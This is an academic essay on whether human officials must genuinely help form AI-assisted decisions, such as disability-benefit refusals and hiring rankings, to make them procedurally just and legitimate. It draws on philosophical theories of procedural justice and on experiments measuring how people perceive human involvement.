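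Susienka quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe called such overseers "largely totemic humans". The officer with sixty letters in his queue could easily become one. His name is on each refusal, and if inspectors come, the office can show that a trained member of staff approved every one.

This undermines the idea that a signature is enough because the signatory will answer for the result, since he can be punished for the decision but can't explain it. It does not by itself establish that he had to take part in forming the decision. The office could remove the unfairness to him by shifting the blame to the managers who set his quota or to the firm that supplied the software, but the claimant would be no better off.

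### Walton's "answerable authorship"

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) tries to identify what is missing when a person has control over a decision but only signs off on it. The paper is a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed. Walton works independently and declares an interest as the founder of a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

His main case is a recruiter whose firm has bought a system for ranking applicants. The system predicts who will become a "high performer", as defined by the firm's past records. The firm encourages the recruiter to override rankings, and she can override any of them, so she does not lack control in the way Elish describes. But no one at the firm decided that this was the right conception of merit for the job; it came with the product. Walton argues that blame for such decisions tends to run "downhill" to whoever is nearest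 to the act and easiest to replace. If the firm dismisses the recruiter, her successor will inherit the same definition.

Walton calls the missing element authorship, meaning answerable judgment about what a decision is for and what it should depend on. Someone must exercise this judgment at five points: choosing the ends the system serves, choosing the standards its outputs must meet, ensuring that someone checks the outputs against reality, deciding that a given output should take effect, and taking responsibility for the final form. A doctor who uses AI to draft her clinical notes can do all five. She has adopted the standards set by her profession, she corrects the draft to match what happened in the room, and she signs the note before it enters the record.

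The proposal separates failures in the disability case that otherwise look alike. The legislature authored the rule about walking. If the scoring model in effect applies a different test, nobody authored that test, and even the most diligent officer cannot correct the problem by checking that the summary agrees with the score. The officer who merely clicks also fails to verify the letter or to decide that it should go out, but those failures are confined to this case.

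Walton does not require the person who signs to have set the ends and standards. An institution can set them in advance, as long as someone confronts the choice and adopts it. Buying software does not meet that condition. Walton also leaves open whether a future AI system could be an author. His account therefore supports human participation in today's systems but does not make it essential to legitimacy, which is not a central term in his argument.

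He may also ask for too much. He says that all five points are necessary, even for a system that sorts customer-support tickets by how likely they are to escalate, where nobody disputes the definition of escalation. In his view, an operator who accepts the order without thinking has authored nothing. That may be so, but it is hard to say who would have a complaint about it.

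## What do theories of procedural justice say about who must take part?

A claimant who loses her benefit can object that the decision is wrong, or that the office reached it unfairly. The second objection is about procedural justice, which is the fairness of the way people reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of its outcome. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have developed theories of procedural justice. These mostly address the claimant's side of the procedure, and deriving any requirement for the officer from them takes further argument.

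### When the procedure makes the result right

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, the right result is defined independently of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. For example, if several people want to divide a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. He will cut equal slices, because the others choose before him and would leave him the smallest. Rawls thinks perfect procedural justice is rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

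A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, since a court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, so a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the result, and any result of a fair procedure is fair. Rawls illustrates this with gambling. If people bet voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, the money is fairly distributed however it ends up. But they must actually place the bets. A distribution isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

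The disability claim is a case of imperfect procedural justice. Whether the claimant meets the rule about walking doesn't depend on what the office concludes, and no procedure is certain to find the answer. So the obvious way to judge the office's procedure is by how often it gets the answer right. Rawls allows for other considerations too, because he wants trial rules to serve the truth in a way consistent with the law's other ends. Still, on this view the officer's reading of the file is valuable mainly because it catches mistakes. If a system caught more of them by itself, imperfect procedural justice would not require an officer.

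Pure procedural justice looks like a more promising basis for requiring an officer's participation. Suppose the office also runs a hardship fund, from which an officer may award whatever he considers reasonable. Within some range there may be no correct sum. If he awards £400, that is the right award because he considered the case and settled on it. If he only signed a figure that the system proposed, the office can't defend the award by saying that he would have chosen £400 anyway, just as a gambler can't collect on a bet that he would have placed but didn't.

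This only works if the fair procedure must include the officer's judgment, and Rawls gives no reason to think so. A lottery can be fair without anyone exercising judgment. His distinction helps explain why skipping a required step can matter even when the result would have been the same, but it doesn't determine which steps should be required. He is also writing about whether outcomes are just, chiefly how a society's institutions distribute income and wealth, rather than whether a particular official is entitled to decide.

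### Fuller on proofs and arguments

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller comes closer to saying what the person who decides must do. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he defines adjudication by how the affected party takes part in it. Whereas voters take part in an election by voting, litigants take part in a case by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and the institution guarantees them the opportunity to do so.

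Fuller rejects the view that adjudication is whatever judges do. A judge at a livestock fair is supposed to be impartial, and might even work for the Department of Agriculture, but nothing about the job obliges him to listen to a farmer's arguments about a cow. In a court or an administrative tribunal, the duties of the office follow from the party's right to argue. Fuller compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's remark that the words "I accuse" presuppose an accuser, an accused, an act, a principle that condemns the act, and somebody before whom the accuser brings the accusation.

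The guarantee covers only the opportunity to take part, so a litigant may say nothing, appeal only to the judge's emotions, or tell the judge to throw dice. The judge, however, must listen. A judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments fails people in a way that a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast does not. The judge must also reach a decision that someone could defend on general grounds. Fuller thinks that if the decision made no pretence of being rational, letting the parties argue would be pointless and the proceeding would become a farce.

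The officer who just clicks is like the sleeping judge, because he hasn't attended to the form, diary and specialist's letter that the claimant sent in as her proofs. If the benefit scheme is adjudication in Fuller's sense, he has failed in a duty of his office, even if the refusal is correct.

But many decisions that organisations now prepare with AI are not much like adjudication. Fuller thinks adjudication is unsuitable for "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the answer affects every other part. His example is a bequest of paintings that two museums had to share equally. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne may depend on whether it is getting the Renoir, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue about. Ranking 400 job applicants for 20 interviews has the same structure. Moving one applicant up pushes another down, and no applicant can present arguments about 399 strangers.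 Fuller adds that nearly every case has some polycentric elements, and that what matters is how far they predominate. They seem minor in the disability claim, which depends on how well one woman can walk, so his account applies much better to that claim than to the ranking.

### What makes a procedure seem fair?

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied which procedures people consider fair. They compared adversarial procedures, in which each side develops its own evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which the decision-maker investigates. They distinguished decision control, the power to determine the result, from process control, the power to determine what evidence and arguments the result will rest on. In their experiments with simulated disputes, people tended to prefer procedures that gave decision control to a third party but left process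 control with the disputants, and even losers thought these fairer. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because people who have given up control over the result want to influence it indirectly.

They later limited this in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), arguing that a neutral third party should control the process as well as the decision when a dispute is purely about the truth, but that the parties should keep process control when their interests conflict. A disability claim involves both kinds of dispute. How far the claimant can walk is a question of fact, but her interest in receiving money also conflicts with the office's need to stay within its budget.

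Under their distinction, the claimant in the AI-assisted office formally has process control, because she decides what to put in the file, and the officer has decision control. But in practice the system selects what the officer sees. If its summary omits the diary, she loses some process control, and he loses some decision control because he is choosing on grounds that the system selected.

Gerald Leventhal took a broader view in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). He proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair:

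- Consistency: the procedure treats different people alike and stays stable over time.
- Bias suppression: decision-makers keep self-interest and fixed preconceptions out of it.
- Accuracy: they rely on good information and informed opinion.
- Correctability: somebody can change or reverse a bad decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure takes account of the concerns and values of those it affects.
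- Ethicality: it fits people's basic moral standards.

None of Leventhal's rules requires the responsible person to have read the file. A scoring model might be more consistent than a group of tired officers. Losing the specialist's caveat on page 87 breaks the accuracy rule, but a better summary would fix that just as well as a more diligent officer would. Leventhal is more helpful for locating a fault, because he divided procedures into components, including choosing decision-makers, setting ground rules and gathering information, and applied his rules to each. A procedure can therefore be unfair at the evidence stage even if nothing goes wrong at the end.

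Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought the earlier theory portrayed people as too calculating. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people also care about procedures as evidence of their standing in a group. When an official treats a person politely and takes her seriously, she learns that she is a valued member of the community, and this matters to her even if she loses. Tyler's later work emphasised neutrality, trust in the authority's motives, and respect.

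Of the three psychological theories, this relational one gives the most weight to the officer's attention, because reading four months of someone's symptom diary is a way of taking her seriously. But the theory concerns the message she receives, and she rarely knows whether anyone read the diary. A warm letter from an officer who approved the decision with a click might therefore do more for her sense of standing than a curt letter from an officer who spent the morning on her file.

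Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report in *An integrative framework* that the fairness of outcomes has more influence on people's satisfaction with a result, while procedural fairness has more influence on how they evaluate the institution behind it. The latter is close to perceived legitimacy.

### Speaking before the decision and speaking after it

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice only as a way to influence decisions. An experimenter set 179 undergraduates a goal for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. The experiment also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine groups of about 20 students each.

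The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards judged it less fair, but still fairer than those who had no voice did. Relevant information also raised the ratings. Perceived control accounted for some of the benefit of voice but not all, so Thibaut and Walker and Lind and Tyler were each partly right. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) treats it as established that voice works both through perceived control and apart from it. Its two laboratory studies found that people's motivation to speak depended partly on what the authority receiving the grievance was like.

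People may not need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, another laboratory experiment, the opportunity for voice predicted how fair 100 undergraduates thought the procedure was, but whether they spoke up did not. This fits with Fuller's litigant, who has the guarantee even if he stays silent.

The 1990 result is good evidence that timing matters to the person speaking, but the experiment didn't test whether the officer must come in early. A human experimenter set the goal in every condition, and the experiment didn't compare one who thought about the students' opinions with one who approved a goal that a machine had worked out. The stakes were also far lower than in a decision about a disability benefit.

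If voice that comes too late still makes a procedure seem fairer, as the middle result indicates, an office could improve its ratings by inviting comments on letters it does not intend to change. Tyler's *Conditions Leading to Value-Expressive Effects in Judgments of Procedural Justice* (1987) suggests a limit to this. He found that voice without influence over the result made people's dealings with legal authorities seem fairer only if they believed that the authority had considered what they said. People's beliefs about whoever hears them therefore seem to matter, which offers a way to connect the claimant's participation to the officer's.

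### Must the hearer be the officer?

The argument goes like this:

1. The affected person is entitled to voice, which is an opportunity to put her case to whoever decides.
2. She has no such opportunity unless somebody hears her case, and nobody really hears a case that could not move them.
3. A person who meets only a finished result cannot be moved in time.
4. So whoever decides must meet her case before the result is finished.

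The requirement that the case be able to influence the hearer is fairly easy to accept. A judge who stays awake through the arguments but has already signed her verdict is no better than one who sleeps. The requirement is met if what the claimant submitted could have made a difference, even if it changed nothing and she lost.

Much depends on what "finished" means. The file-checking officer's draft was fully written, but the decision was still open, so the claimant's case could persuade him unless seeing the draft had already closed his mind. The officer who reads only the summary is willing to be persuaded, but the claimant's case never reaches him. In the office where refusals go out after ten days, an officer who studies the file on day six is in time, but one who opens it on day twelve is too late.

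So the hearer argument, if it works, requires the officer to encounter the claimant's case while he can still act on it, which is close to what Susienka's argument from dignity required. It also gives a reason to care about framing, because a claimant can persuade the officer on everything the officer asks about and still lose if the system gave the officer the wrong question.

One difficulty is that the theories behind the argument concern the affected person's participation, and the argument extends to the officer through the words "whoever decides" in its first premise. Thibaut and Walker, Leventhal, and Lind and Tyler have no rule about how the third party must divide the work of deciding. Fuller does derive a duty to attend to the arguments, but an institution might meet it by sharing the work. One official could interview the claimant, another could examine the medical evidence, and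 the person who signs could rely on both. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the claimant's case reaches the person who signs.

Another difficulty is that the psychological theories describe what people believe, so they don't settle whether the office is entitled to decide. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state that they study perceptions of justice, not any objective definition of it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief among those subject to a power that it is rightfully exercised. He makes a good case that such beliefs matter, since the public might not accept the authority of even a perfectly benevolent AI.

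Perceived and normative legitimacy could easily differ here. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) discuss a sketch from the comedy series *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." The sketch is funny because we expect reasons. Showing the claimant the algorithm would only make the scene more absurd, so they recommend that public bodies justify their decisions without disclosing the whole process, and argue that this could be enough for perceived legitimacy. If they are right, a well-written letter explaining the decision might satisfy a claimant even if nobody had heard their case.

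The hardest objection is that the system might count as the hearer. Suppose the claimant adds another month of diary entries and her score rises from 31 to 58, so she is no longer classed as a likely refusal. Her evidence has then changed the result before the decision is final. The system also processes all 140 pages for every claimant, even one whose file arrives just before the office closes on a Friday.

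Defenders of the hearer argument can reply that responding to an input is not the same as responding to an argument. Fuller's litigant appeals to a principle and expects an answer in terms of that principle. A scoring model that takes walking distance as a number cannot respond to the claim that distance is the wrong thing to measure. This reply seems right about scoring models, but a language model given the same objection may well produce a different draft because of it. It is not obvious what further responsiveness the claimant could demand.

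A person affected by a decision could demand a hearer who has authority, or one who can take responsibility for what happens to her. Both demands are reasonable, but they come from the arguments about entrustment and dignity. The hearer argument can't establish them from the idea of voice alone. It adds that if a human with authority must hear her, the hearing must happen before the matter is closed.

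### Giving the affected person more power

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises work on human oversight for usually focusing on the judge, caseworker or recruiter who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the judgment can still understand, question and reshape it.

Ji's reason is that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it. They turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score, and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Even research on "recourse", which tries to tell rejected applicants what they could change to get a better result, usually starts after somebody has fixed the target. People may then apply, comply or fail to appeal, and so appear to have made a meaningful choice. Ji calls this the illusion of opting. The term adapts the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's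 distinction between opting, in which a person confronts a momentous choice as her own, and drifting, in which she ends up somewhere through inertia.

This seriously challenges the focus on the officer. If the system is scoring whether the claimant can walk 50 metres at all, she is more likely than the officer to notice that the question is wrong, because she knows what her bad days are like. The officer does little to help her by answering the wrong question carefully. Showing her the system's question and letting her correct it before anyone scores the claim might protect her better than doubling the time the officer spends on the file.

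But Ji's leading examples are of people making decisions about their own lives, such as a student who chooses a computer science degree because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs it leads to. Unlike the student, who can reconsider what he wants, the claimant can't rewrite the statute, and other claimants and taxpayers have an interest in what it requires. When she says that the system has asked the wrong question, she can shape the question only if someone has the authority to decide whether she is right and to change it. That person need not be the officer who signs her letter.

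In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base their account of procedural justice in court on contestation, the litigant's ability to challenge what an AI system has contributed to the case. They compare several theories of why this matters. Utilitarians value contestation because it corrects errors. Dignitarians value it because it respects the litigant as a rational and autonomous agent, whether or not the judgment changes. Relational theorists also value it in itself, but see the litigant as a social being whose relationships with others matter. Metikoš and van Domselaar propose that a relational approach could protect contestation best in practice.

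Much of the discussion concerns explanations, because litigants can't challenge reasoning they can't see. ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes, gives its users only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by their legal merits and gives specific reasons for each result. Specific reasons seem more useful to a litigant, but they may be plausible without accurately describing how the system reached its result. A litigant could then refute the stated reason without addressing the real one.

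Unlike the hearer argument, this approach emphasizes the affected person's chance to dispute the material behind a decision. Suppose a judge writes every word of her judgment herself but relies on an AI system's risk profile that she never mentions. She has taken a full part in forming the decision, but the defendant has had no chance to dispute the profile. He might be better off with a judge who relies heavily on the system but discloses everything it produced. Human participation in forming a decision is therefore not enough for procedural justice.

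The judge's participation may still be necessary, because someone has to rule on a challenge. If the defendant shows that the profile has confused him with his brother, she has to at least understand the point and set the profile aside, unless a court of appeal can do this for her. But she has less to do when a defendant raises no challenge, and if contestation is what matters, it is harder to explain what she owes him.

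### Justifying the support itself

Benefit offices and courts can also ask whether they should use a given system at all. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) propose a test for this that does not depend on the officer. Their paper, *What is legitimate Decision Support?*, comes from operational research, the study of how to help organisations make decisions. They argue that decision support is legitimate if someone produces a justification for it that convinces the people it addresses, and has actively sought as many and as diverse counter-arguments as possible, including from outsiders and people on the margins of the process.

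The search for counter-arguments is meant to prevent manipulation. Without it, the most persuasive adviser would be the most legitimate. Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply the test to COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. Critics and defenders disagreed about whether it was fair, but each side could appeal to a different definition of fairness, and many of these definitions are incompatible. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think the problem was that the tool imposed one conception of fairness on everyone without discussion.

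The benefit office would have gained a lot from such a search. If its supplier had asked people with relapsing conditions what was wrong with using a single number for walking distance, somebody would surely have said that they have good days and bad days, and the supplier could have corrected the model before any claimant lost money. An officer checking one file at a time could not have achieved as much.

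The theory is less convincing as a complete account of legitimacy. Meinard and Tsoukiàs claim that if the search is thorough and every objection is effectively answered, the justification will by definition convince everyone. But people can reject a good argument because they dislike its conclusion, and it would be strange if that made the support illegitimate. Requiring the justification to convince people also makes the test depend on perceived legitimacy, when it is supposed to be partly normative. Meinard and Tsoukiàs themselves point out that, in practice, a few representatives usually speak for a large group, and advisers build on tools and reports that others made for different purposes, so nobody can reopen every choice.

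They also accept that any justification is provisional, because new objections can always arise. This concession matters most for the claimant because the supplier carries out its search before she makes her claim, so the search can't include her specialist's letter on page 87 of her file. Some part of the procedure must still be able to take that letter into account when her file arrives.

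## Do the people affected care when the human takes part?

Unlike the 1990 experiment on voice, more recent experiments vary how much of a decision a machine makes. Participants then say how fair or legitimate they find the procedure. In most of these experiments, people dislike a machine deciding alone. It is much less clear whether they care how much a human does when one is involved.

### Choosing between hiring systems

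Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe each option with a short list of features, each set independently at random, and ask people to choose. This lets the researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over the other features.

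Each respondent chose between two systems eight times. In one pair, System A let the AI decide alone, wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B had a human decide on the AI's suggestions and gave a meaningful explanation, but wrongly rejected about 30%. The systems could also differ in whether applicants could ask for a human from the start, whether a human would review a rejection, and whether an independent auditor checked for bias.

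| Feature | Change in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.287 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.257 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | +0.285 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

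Respondents chose a system 32% of the time when the AI decided alone and 60% of the time when a human decided with suggestions from the AI. On average, putting a human in charge of the decision attracted applicants about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

The difference of 0.030 between the two human arrangements is relevant to how the decision is formed, because a human makes the final decision in both. The human can look at every application when the AI only makes suggestions, but chooses only among those who passed when the AI screens first, like the hiring manager who saw 20 candidates out of 400. The difference therefore roughly measures how much applicants care whether a human is involved when the system discards people. They do seem to care, since a difference this size is very unlikely to be chance in such a large sample, but it is only about a tenth of the effect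 of having a human decide at all.

That difference is surprisingly small, because when the software rejects an applicant at screening, it has in effect decided alone, and respondents strongly disliked systems that decide alone. The wording may explain it, since both descriptions end in "human decides" and neither specifies who reads the rejected applications. Respondents may also have been sceptical of "AI suggests, human decides", the better-looking arrangement, because it doesn't promise that the human reads anything and would also fairly describe the clicking officer. And many of the systems offered human review or evaluation as a separate feature, so applicants could often reach a person even if the software had screened them out. The experiment's results don't separate these explanations.

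### Is the human there to catch mistakes?

If applicants want a human involved because humans catch errors, that preference should be stronger when the system makes more errors. Wang and colleagues designed their study to test this for human involvement and the other protections. They decided in advance to treat a change in a feature's effect as negligible if it was less than 0.05 between the lowest and highest error rates.

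Appeal is the clearest case because its obvious purpose is to reverse wrongful rejections, yet its effect changed by only 0.001 as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. The effects of the bias audit and the option to ask for a human also stayed within the limit.

Having a human decide raised the probability that people chose an option by 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, by 0.289 when it rejected 20%, and by 0.239 when it rejected 30%. The drop at 30% was too large to count as negligible under the test, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a different standard model (a logit). They therefore do not conclude that people value a human less when errors are common. There is also no sign that people value a human more when errors are common.

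This fits Lind and Tyler's relational theory, which holds that people value procedures partly as signs of their own standing. But it also fits other explanations. For example, applicants who read that a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people even with a human deciding may conclude that the human isn't much use. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that applicants may trust appeals less when the system makes more errors. No system in the study had a wrongful rejection rate below 10%, so the results don't extend to the nearly perfect system Susienka imagines.

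The researchers also checked whether the small preference for suggestions over screening grew with the error rate. It should, because only a human who sees all the applications can accept a good one that the AI would reject. The estimated change was just 0.005, but the confidence interval runs from −0.026 to 0.036, so the preference could have more than doubled or almost vanished without the study detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence about why people want a human at the earlier stage.

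*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment, though not one about AI, in which people valued participation largely for what it would get them. Engel and his colleagues had participants earn money through a tedious task and pay 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable causes. Participants could pay for a say in which causes received it, and they paid more when they would have more influence. The researchers concluded that participants mainly wanted to direct the money to causes they favored, rather than to take part for its own sake, since most believed, correctly, that other people would vote for causes they themselves approved of. Participants paid for this influence with money they had earned, whereas in the hiring experiment having a human involved cost respondents nothing.

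### Who goes first?

Some studies vary whether the human or the AI acts first. In *Who should be first?*, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied two-stage personnel decisions, where the first stage narrows the field and the second is the final choice. In one experiment, 134 employees in the United States considered a job-interview process in which either the AI or a human handled the first stage. The other experiment concerned promotions and also varied how capable the AI was.

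People judged the process less fair when the human went first and the AI second. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is because people think whoever makes the final choice has more power over them, and they doubt that AI is capable enough to have that power. This would also explain why the order mattered less when people thought the AI was highly capable.

Ling, Shao and Cai (2026), in *Who Leads the Dance?*, found that participants preferred the AI to act before the human in each of three online experiments, on financial investment, consumer recommendations and promotion at work. Participants were more satisfied with the AI first, and they rated both the procedure and the distribution of outcomes as fairer. The order mattered more when the outcome was bad for them and when they thought the AI was less capable.

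In these results, people apparently prefer the human to come last. They may simply object to the AI having the final say, which it does when the human goes first in a two-stage process, so the results may not count against the idea that the human should form a view early. The assess-first officer goes both first and last, because he forms a provisional view before consulting the AI and then makes the decision. To find out whether claimants value his early work, an experiment would have to give the human the final say in every condition and vary only whether he studies the case before he sees the AI's answer.

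The hiring experiment comes a little closer to testing this, because a human made the final decision in both of the arrangements that included one. Respondents slightly preferred the arrangement in which the AI had not already removed some of the candidates. This suggests that people want a human to make the final decision and also, much less strongly, want that person to see more of what came before it.

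### Telling people how much the human does

Labels like "human decides" don't tell respondents what the human does. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) comes closest to specifying this. The study recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace and assigned each person one of four arrangements, applied to three public decisions: where police should carry out body searches, which students a school should admit, and where a country should settle refugees. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without knowing the outcome of any particular case.

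In the human-only arrangement, an official analysed the case material and decided. In the machine-only arrangement, an algorithm did both and nobody could override it. In the two intermediate arrangements, the algorithm presented an assessment to an official, who had discretion to decide. With high involvement, the official always made his own in-depth analysis. With low involvement, he did so only in some cases and usually relied on the algorithm alone.

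| Arrangement | Mean fairness rating (1–7) | Mean accuracy rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, high human involvement | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human only | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, low human involvement | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine only | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The comparison between high and low involvement is the best evidence so far that people care about the official's part in forming a decision. Both descriptions include the same algorithm and an official with the same authority, but in the high-involvement one he examines the material himself more often. That difference raised scores by 0.36 points, while giving a machine-only system an official who has discretion but usually follows the algorithm raised them by only 0.20. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, most of the effect came from having any human decide. The two scales aren't comparable, but the human's work seems to matter more to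 people when they can read what he does.

People rated high human involvement fairer than the human-only arrangement, so they don't simply want as much human judgment as possible. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about accuracy partly to explain this preference, and found that people considered high involvement the most accurate arrangement. When they controlled for perceived accuracy, high involvement's advantage over the human-only arrangement shrank to borderline statistical significance. Its advantage over low involvement remained clear, and so did people's dislike of the machine acting alone. However, participants rated accuracy immediately after rating fairness, so some may have called a procedure accurate because they already thought it fair.

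The ratings also depended on who the human was. For body searches, people rated a police officer acting alone no fairer than an algorithm acting alone (4.51 and 4.50). For school admissions, they rated a human admissions board fairer than the algorithm (5.15 and 4.70). Admissions was also the only setting where they rated decisions with low human involvement clearly less fair than purely human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that distrust of the police may explain the body search result. They also point out that a board of several people made the admissions decision, while a single officer made the others.

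Even with low involvement, the official in the study sometimes analyses the case and can reverse the algorithm's decision whenever he likes. No participant read about an official who rubber-stamps decisions, such as one who approves sixty letters without opening a file, so the study can't show how people would rate him. The participants also knew what the official did because the researchers had told them, whereas a benefit claimant usually has to rely on what the office says.

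### When officials only approve

In *With AI through the energy crisis?* (2026), Lünich, Roth and Starke gave 1,205 German citizens a description of how a region chooses sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using technical and geographical data together with data on local acceptance. In the other, a citizens' council selected them. Officials from the regional authority had to approve the result in both versions, so the versions differed in who chose the sites submitted for approval.

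Lünich and colleagues measured several kinds of perceived legitimacy on five-point scales. Input legitimacy is the sense that people like oneself could influence the process. Throughput legitimacy covers whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate, and output legitimacy covers its results. The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy. The study found no detectable difference on the other measures, whether or not the description presented energy supply as a matter of national security. People who trusted AI more rated the AI-supported process higher on fairness.

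This is weak evidence that people don't mind AI forming a decision as long as officials approve it, because a citizens' council also gives ordinary people a visible part in the process, and the input questions were about that. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two institutional arrangements and did not isolate the effect of AI. They suspect the difference would have been smaller if they had compared the AI with an ordinary planning procedure.

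More importantly for the dispute about signatures, the officials played the same limited part in both versions. The study can therefore show how people feel about an AI system replacing a council before an official gives approval, but not whether they would have thought better of an official who examined the sites himself.

Its results do agree with earlier work on who has the final say. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020). Participants saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. *Humans versus machines* likewise reports that people rated automated recommendations to a human as fairer than full automation and about as fair as mainly human decisions. Human involvement improved ratings especially for decisions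 about jobs and prison.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What varied | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Who decides, error rate and four protections | Any human decision-maker, strongly; suggestions over screening, slightly |
| Jiang and colleagues | Order of human and AI | AI first, human last |
| Ling and colleagues | Order of human and AI | AI first, human last |
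| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | How much the human analyses | Algorithm plus a full human analysis |
| Lünich and colleagues | Who proposes before officials approve | Citizens' council, on input legitimacy only |

The main disagreement is over whether the human's share of the work makes much difference. It made a modest difference in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's vignettes and very little in the hiring experiment.

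Much of this is probably due to how much the researchers told participants. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described the official's analysis in several sentences, while the job seekers got a label of a few words. The format may matter too. The job seekers could easily compare "AI decides alone" with "human decides" because they saw the two side by side, whereas each of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants saw only one arrangement.

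Studies of "human involvement" also give the human different roles. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. They suggest that the results may differ because their own respondents read about a human who makes the decision. People may well see little value in a human who only supervises.

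Knowing the outcome can also change how people judge a decision. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no overall difference in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decision-making, but people thought a decision was less biased when it had turned out well. A claimant who opens a refusal letter learns the outcome before she thinks about the procedure, so experiments that don't specify an outcome may not predict her reaction well. Nearly all of these studies also asked people about imaginary decisions, and none of the job seekers risked losing a job by choosing a system with more errors.

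### What acceptance can and cannot establish

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only perceived legitimacy, which Engel calls largely a matter of belief. He adds that it isn't closely related to how well a government performs, and that managing it is a classic task of government. AI could help governments manage it by tailoring the message to each citizen.

In the hiring study, Wang and colleagues also asked, separately from the eight choices, whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide in this way, which is very nearly the question of entitlement. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint, while the average intention to apply to such employers was 3.24. About 8% of respondents doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. People need jobs, so applying doesn't show that they accept how the employer will treat them.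 The question was about AI hiring in general, so the answers can't show whether a human decision-maker would have made the employer's right seem stronger.

Perceived legitimacy can also rise when the person who decides takes no larger part in forming the decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people, using a system in which an AI interviewer collects personal experiences of policy issues. An interactive display then shows those experiences alongside predicted support for a policy. People who used the display thought the decisions more legitimate, even though every decision went against their stated preferences. Learning why other people disagree with you may be a good reason to accept a decision you didn't want.

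People can favor human involvement even when it doesn't improve decisions. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations when they could adjust them, but the resulting decisions were less accurate.

Suppose two benefit offices send out the same refusal letter, which states that a trained officer decided the claim. In one office the officer read the file, and in the other he clicked to approve the refusal without reading it. The claimants can't tell the difference, so in a survey they would presumably rate the two offices as equally legitimate. If the statement reassures people, the second office benefits as much as the first without doing the work of reviewing claims. Ji describes a subtler version of this problem, in which an official remains formally responsible while the system shapes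 what she attends to and how confident she feels, which the letter wouldn't reveal either.

It would help to run the missing experiment, in which participants would rate four officers who have the same authority and reach the same result. One assesses the case first, one checks the file, one reads the summary and one only clicks. If people rated the clicking officer far below the others, an office that hides what he does could not defend itself by citing public acceptance, because the public would be accepting a different procedure from the one the office uses. Stone and Mittelstadt raise the same difficulty about consent.

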